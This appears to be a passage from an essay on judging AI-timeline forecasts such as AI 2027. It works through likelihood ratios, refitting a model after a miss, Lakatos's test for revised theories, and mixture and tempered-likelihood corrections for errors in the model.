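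Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates back further during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the model behind the AI 2027 scenario and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI.

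Several newspapers overstated Kokotajlo's revision by comparing his earlier most likely year with his new median. The scenario was set in 2027 because he thought that was the most likely single year, but his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Measuring from 2027 to his new median exaggerates the change by about a year.

The authors moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates in April 2026, partly because they had shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

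The grades provide another way to forecast. The authors write a detailed path, wait, measure how fast events are moving along it, and stretch or shrink the rest of the path to match:

new date = start + (date in the scenario − start) / pace

The scenario starts in April 2025, and its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months before the takeoff become 32, so it starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

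This method assumes that one factor applies to everything, including a takeoff that nobody has observed. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario combines two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap to AI that does most office work. Accuracy about the first story is weak evidence about the second. In reply to a related claim in the post, Lifland said he expects plenty of evidence before AGI that would distinguish the two outlooks, but that it will take care to interpret.

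Todd (2026) applied a similar correction to AI companies' leaders in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found these leaders slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months, which corresponds to a pace between 0.33 and 1.

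### Why a scenario needs a spread

A pace of 0.65 is not yet evidence for or against anyone, because a scenario describes a single path and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives, and that exact path was always going to be wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the authors tried to make a highly detailed scenario as plausible as possible, knowing that many of its details were individually unlikely.

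He also explained why a writer can't just choose the most likely event at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is 63%. A story built from the most likely outcome for each month would be too calm, and a story that includes a drastic event will usually put it in the wrong month. Counting wrong details therefore doesn't measure how bad the forecast was.

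A reader has to supply a spread to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose that the logarithm of the pace follows a normal curve under both views. The insider's curve is centred on a pace of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 68% of the probability lies between 0.82 and 1.22. The generalist's is centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, for a 68% range of 0.13 to 0.67. These centres and spreads are invented, and neither side has endorsed them.

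The height of each curve at the observed pace is proportional to

exp(−z²/2) / standard deviation

where z is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. The natural log of 0.65 is −0.43, which is 2.15 standard deviations below the insider's centre and 0.97 above the generalist's. The heights are 0.098/0.2 = 0.49 for the insider and 0.63/0.8 = 0.78 for the generalist. The February grade therefore favours the generalist by 0.78/0.49, or 1.6:1.

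The table repeats this for other grades, and for an insider with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Observed pace | Insider's standard deviation is 0.2 | Insider's standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 7.3:1 against the insider | 1.2:1 for the insider |
| 0.65 | 1.6:1 against the insider | 1.8:1 for the insider |
| 0.8 | 4.6:1 for the insider | 3.1:1 for the insider |
| 0.84 | 6.3:1 for the insider | 3.4:1 for the insider |
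| 1.0 | 12:1 for the insider | 5:1 for the insider |

With the narrower spread, the choice of average determines which forecaster the evidence favours. Of the two averages in the February document, 0.58 favours the generalist by 7.3:1 and 0.84 favours the insider by 6.3:1. The middle of the August range, 0.8, favours the insider by 4.6:1. Progress was still slower than in the scenario, but the generalist expected it to be much slower.

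In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since most of the team expected things to take longer. This helps in choosing the insider's curve. If 80% of the insider's probability lies below a pace of 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the curve's centre is about 0.85. The February grade then favours the insider by 2.7:1.

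Cotra's time-horizon forecast shows how much uncertainty one insider considered reasonable. Its 60% range is 15 to 40 hours. Measured in doublings, that is 0.70 to 1.33 times the expected growth, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the insider forecast has that spread and is centred on 1.0, growth at 0.65 times the expected pace favours the insider by 1.8:1.

The generalist's curve is just as debatable. If the generalist had expected a pace of 0.6 instead of 0.3, with the same wide spread, the February grade would favor the generalist over the sharper insider by 2.5:1.

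Under most of these assumptions, the evidence from 2025 is weak. A reader who starts at even odds and accepts the 1.6:1 ratio should lower the insider's chance of having the better view from 50% to 38%. That is far from refuting the insider's view, and three of the alternatives above would raise that chance instead.

### Rejecting, refitting or widening the model

After a miss, a forecaster can reject the model, refit it to the new data, or keep it and widen its predictions.

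Rejecting the method makes sense when the result is very improbable under any reasonable version of the model. A pace of 0.4 would have shifted the odds against the insider by about 8,500:1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but by only 3.1:1 with 0.5. Before giving up on the method, a reader should therefore ask whether its main claim failed or only its stated precision. A miss may also discredit a single piece of evidence and leave the broader claim largely untested. The faulty time-horizon graph was a reason to discard the graph, but it provides little evidence about whether trends in AI continue.

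The scenario's forecasters mostly responded by refitting their model. Setting the pace to 0.65 is a sensible way to forecast next year, but the result used to fit the model can't also count as evidence for it. If the insider centres the curve on 0.65 and keeps the standard deviation of 0.2, the February grade appears to favour the insider by 6.4:1. But the insider chose 0.65 because of that grade, and would have chosen another number after a different grade.

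To score the flexible model fairly, we have to use what it predicted before the pace was known. Suppose the insider's uncertainty about the pace had a standard deviation of 0.5, and results scatter around the true pace with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.54, and the February grade then favours the insider by 1.7:1. The free parameter reduces the insider's advantage by a factor of 3.7, which is the penalty that MacKay's Occam factor describes.

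The refitted model earns full credit only for later results. At first sight, the next grade went against it. If a pace of 0.65 covers the nine months to the end of 2025 and 0.8 covers the 16 months to August 2026, the pace in the last seven months was

(0.8 × 16 − 0.65 × 9) / 7 = 1.0

With standard deviations of 0.2, a pace of 1.0 favours the original scenario over the refitted one by 10:1. This ratio is too high because the two grades used different lists of measures, but it shows that a refit can follow one slow year too closely.

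The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failure and usually change one of its supporting assumptions instead. He called a series of such changes progressive if each one leads to a new prediction and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain results that are already known.

Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravitation.

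Lakatos's test separates the two changes Kokotajlo made in April 2026. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 predicts longer time horizons within the year, so METR's measurements can show whether the change was right. Lowering the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one makes no new prediction about measurements. It reduces the number of doublings needed by 1.6, which brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo may have judged well, but only the arrival of an Automated Coder can test this change, and he shouldn't get credit for it until then.

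In the November revision, Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. They had filtered their model's simulated futures and got a median of February 2027. They then added a second filter, which kept only futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May. This moved the median later, because the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of the futures that passed the first filter. Even their slowest extrapolation points to mid-2028, so the next 18 months should show which repair was best.

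Tadepalli thinks people updated on METR's report too quickly, and calls their updates suspiciously asymmetric. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research at one company. Many people with long timelines accept that AI research may be automated soon, but expect AI to need data from other fields before it can match experts in every field. METR's report doesn't test that expectation, so anyone who refits a whole forecast to it is assuming an answer to the main disagreement.

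Widening the next forecast is the most cautious response to a miss. A forecaster who has missed by more than expected has learned something about the size of their errors, and should usually widen. But a wider forecast gains less support when it is right. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.2, an insider who hits a pace of exactly 1.0 gains support of 5:1 instead of 12:1.

### Allowing for errors in the model

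All these calculations take the published curves literally. No forecaster believes that a simple model is exactly right, and treating it as if it were can let one bad result outweigh years of good ones. In the time-horizon example with two normal curves, a result four standard deviations from the insider's centre carried a penalty of 450:1. Most people would suspect a flaw in the model before they believed such a result was an extraordinary accident.

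One remedy is to mix in a second distribution. Suppose the insider gives 90% weight to their own model and 10% to the generalist's, to cover the chance that their own is wrong. If r is the insider's probability divided by the generalist's, the ratio after mixing is

0.9r + 0.1

However small r becomes, 0.9r + 0.1 never falls below 0.1, so no result can count more than 10:1 against the insider. Without the added 0.1, the penalty would have no limit. In exchange, the insider loses less than a tenth of the credit for a hit. A hit that would have counted 4:1 in the insider's favor now counts 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 = 3.7:1.

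The mixture is still an ordinary probability forecast. If the generalist is right, the average of r is 1, so the average of 0.9r + 0.1 is also 1. The mixture therefore gives the insider no unfair advantage, as long as it was set before the result.

The combined penalty for several misses depends on whether the 10% applies to each result separately or to the model as a whole. Suppose an insider has two misses, each with a penalty of 17:1. If each result has its own 10% chance of being one the model can't handle, each penalty shrinks to 6.5:1 and together they come to 43:1. If there is instead a 10% chance that the whole model is wrong, the combined penalty is 9.7:1, and it can't exceed 10:1 however many misses there are. The second version suits errors that persist, such as a mistaken assumption about how AI research works.

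The cap protects the forecaster's reputation more than it protects confidence in the model. After a 450:1 miss, the generalist's distribution holds 98% of the mixture's weight. An insider who applied the mixture to the model as a whole has lost only 10:1, but must now forecast almost exactly as the generalist does. An insider who keeps making the original predictions can't also claim the cap.

Lifland made an informal allowance of this kind in April 2025. Two versions of the scenario's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project records that Lifland chose 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or leave out important factors. The model did need corrections. But Lifland's allowance only moved the date later, and the surprise in November was in the faster direction. A distribution meant to cover unknown errors should include futures both faster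 and slower than the model predicts.

### Tempered likelihoods

Statisticians have a second remedy, which weakens all the evidence instead of capping the worst of it. They raise the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × rᵝ

With β = 1/2, a likelihood ratio of 16:1 becomes 4:1. With β = 1, the update is the same as Bayes' rule, and with β = 0 the evidence leaves the reader's odds unchanged. Statisticians call a likelihood raised to a power in this way a tempered likelihood.

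The case for raising the likelihood to an exponent below one is that Bayes' rule assumes one of the models being compared is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that when none of them is, Bayesian inference can fail even in simple regression problems, and more data may not fix the problem. Their method, SafeBayes, estimates the exponent, which they call a learning rate, from the data. It tends to choose a small one when the usual calculation has not settled on a consistent answer.

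In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) derive a similar formula in a different way. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses the probability of exactly the observed data under a model. They use the probability that the model would produce data close to those observed. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) explains that this amounts to assuming the model generated ideal data, which were then corrupted by a limited amount. For one natural measure of closeness, the probability Miller and Dunson use is approximately the ordinary likelihood raised to a power.

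In that approximation, n observations get the exponent α/(α + n), where a larger α means more trust in the model. If α is 10, then 20 observations get an exponent of 1/3 and count as about seven. The record never counts as more than ten observations, however long it gets.

*Physical Bayesian modelling of the non-linear matter distribution* (2018) infers the distribution of matter in the nearby universe from galaxy counts. Tempering its likelihood, by raising it to the power β, has the same effect as using only a fraction β of the galaxies, so it discards some real information but adds none that is false. The forecasting tournament's correction for correlated results had the same form, because treating four results as one means raising their combined ratio to the power 1/4.

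The two remedies treat small and large ratios differently:

| Raw ratio | With a 10% mixture | With β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 for the insider | 3.7:1 for | 2:1 for |
| 1.6:1 against the insider | 1.5:1 against | 1.3:1 against |
| 17:1 against the insider | 6.5:1 against | 4.1:1 against |
| 450:1 against the insider | 9.8:1 against | 21:1 against |
| 8,500:1 against the insider | 10:1 against | 92:1 against |

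Tempering halves the logarithm of every ratio, so it shrinks a correct forecaster's gain as much as a mistaken forecaster's loss, and it puts no upper limit on the ratio. A mixture barely changes moderate results. The mixture fits better if the worry is that the model might fail completely, while tempering fits better if the worry is that every result is a little less informative than it looks.

Neither remedy changes much for the February grade of *AI 2027*, because 1.6:1 was already weak evidence. The choices of spread and average mattered far more.

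### Do these allowances excuse overconfidence?

A critic can object that the insider published a narrow forecast, got attention for it, and now wants a smaller penalty for missing. Forecasters who were honest about their uncertainty from the start don't need that leniency.

The objection is right about allowances made after the result. Suppose the insider may choose between standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 once the pace is known. At a pace of 1.0, the insider picks the narrow curve, and the evidence favors the insider 12:1. At 0.65, the insider picks the wide curve, which changes the evidence from 1.6:1 against the insider to 1.8:1 in favor. If the generalist is right, the insider's average ratio should be 1, but this choice raises it to 1.41. In the earlier comparison with a bettor, the insider would make an average profit of 41% at fair odds without knowing anything.

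An allowance set in advance has no such effect, and it reduces the credit the insider gets whenever the forecast is right. The reader also has reasons to make one, because a published curve is an imperfect record of what a forecaster believes, and a spreadsheet error shouldn't settle a dispute about the future of AI. In fairness to the critic, the reader should fix the size of the allowance beforehand, apply it to both sides, and show the raw ratio next to the adjusted one. Anyone can then see from the raw figures if a forecaster repeatedly needs the allowance.

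Generalists need it at least as much. Todd found that superforecasters, along with the general public, had underestimated AI progress more than the other groups. When they were wrong, they had often given a very low probability to something that then happened.

Take a generalist who gave 2% to an event to which the insider gave 50%. If it happens, the raw ratio is 25:1 for the insider. A generalist who had mixed in 10% of the insider's forecast would have given the event 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, which cuts the ratio to 7.4:1. If the event hadn't happened, the mixture would have reduced the generalist's gain only from 2:1 to 1.9:1. When both sides mix in 10% of the other's forecast, the ratio becomes

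(0.9r + 0.1) / (0.1r + 0.9)

No single result can then favour either side by more than 9:1, and the 25:1 ratio becomes 6.6:1. With β = 1/2, the 25:1 ratio would become 5:1.

If "all models are wrong" excuses the insider's slow year, it also excuses the generalist's 2%. Anyone who instead counts the 25:1 against the generalist has to accept that a pace of 0.4 would have counted 8,500:1 against the sharper insider.

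The generalist has the same three ways to respond. Lifland refitted in July 2022, when his views were much closer to the generalists'. A year earlier he had expected transformative AI around 2060, partly because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. After badly underestimating scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, he moved his median to about 2050.

Others may respond to a surprise in mathematics by saying that mathematics is special because a computer can check the answers. That repair passes the first part of Lakatos's test if it comes with a forecast, such as a low probability that AI will be able to carry out long, open-ended projects by a stated date.
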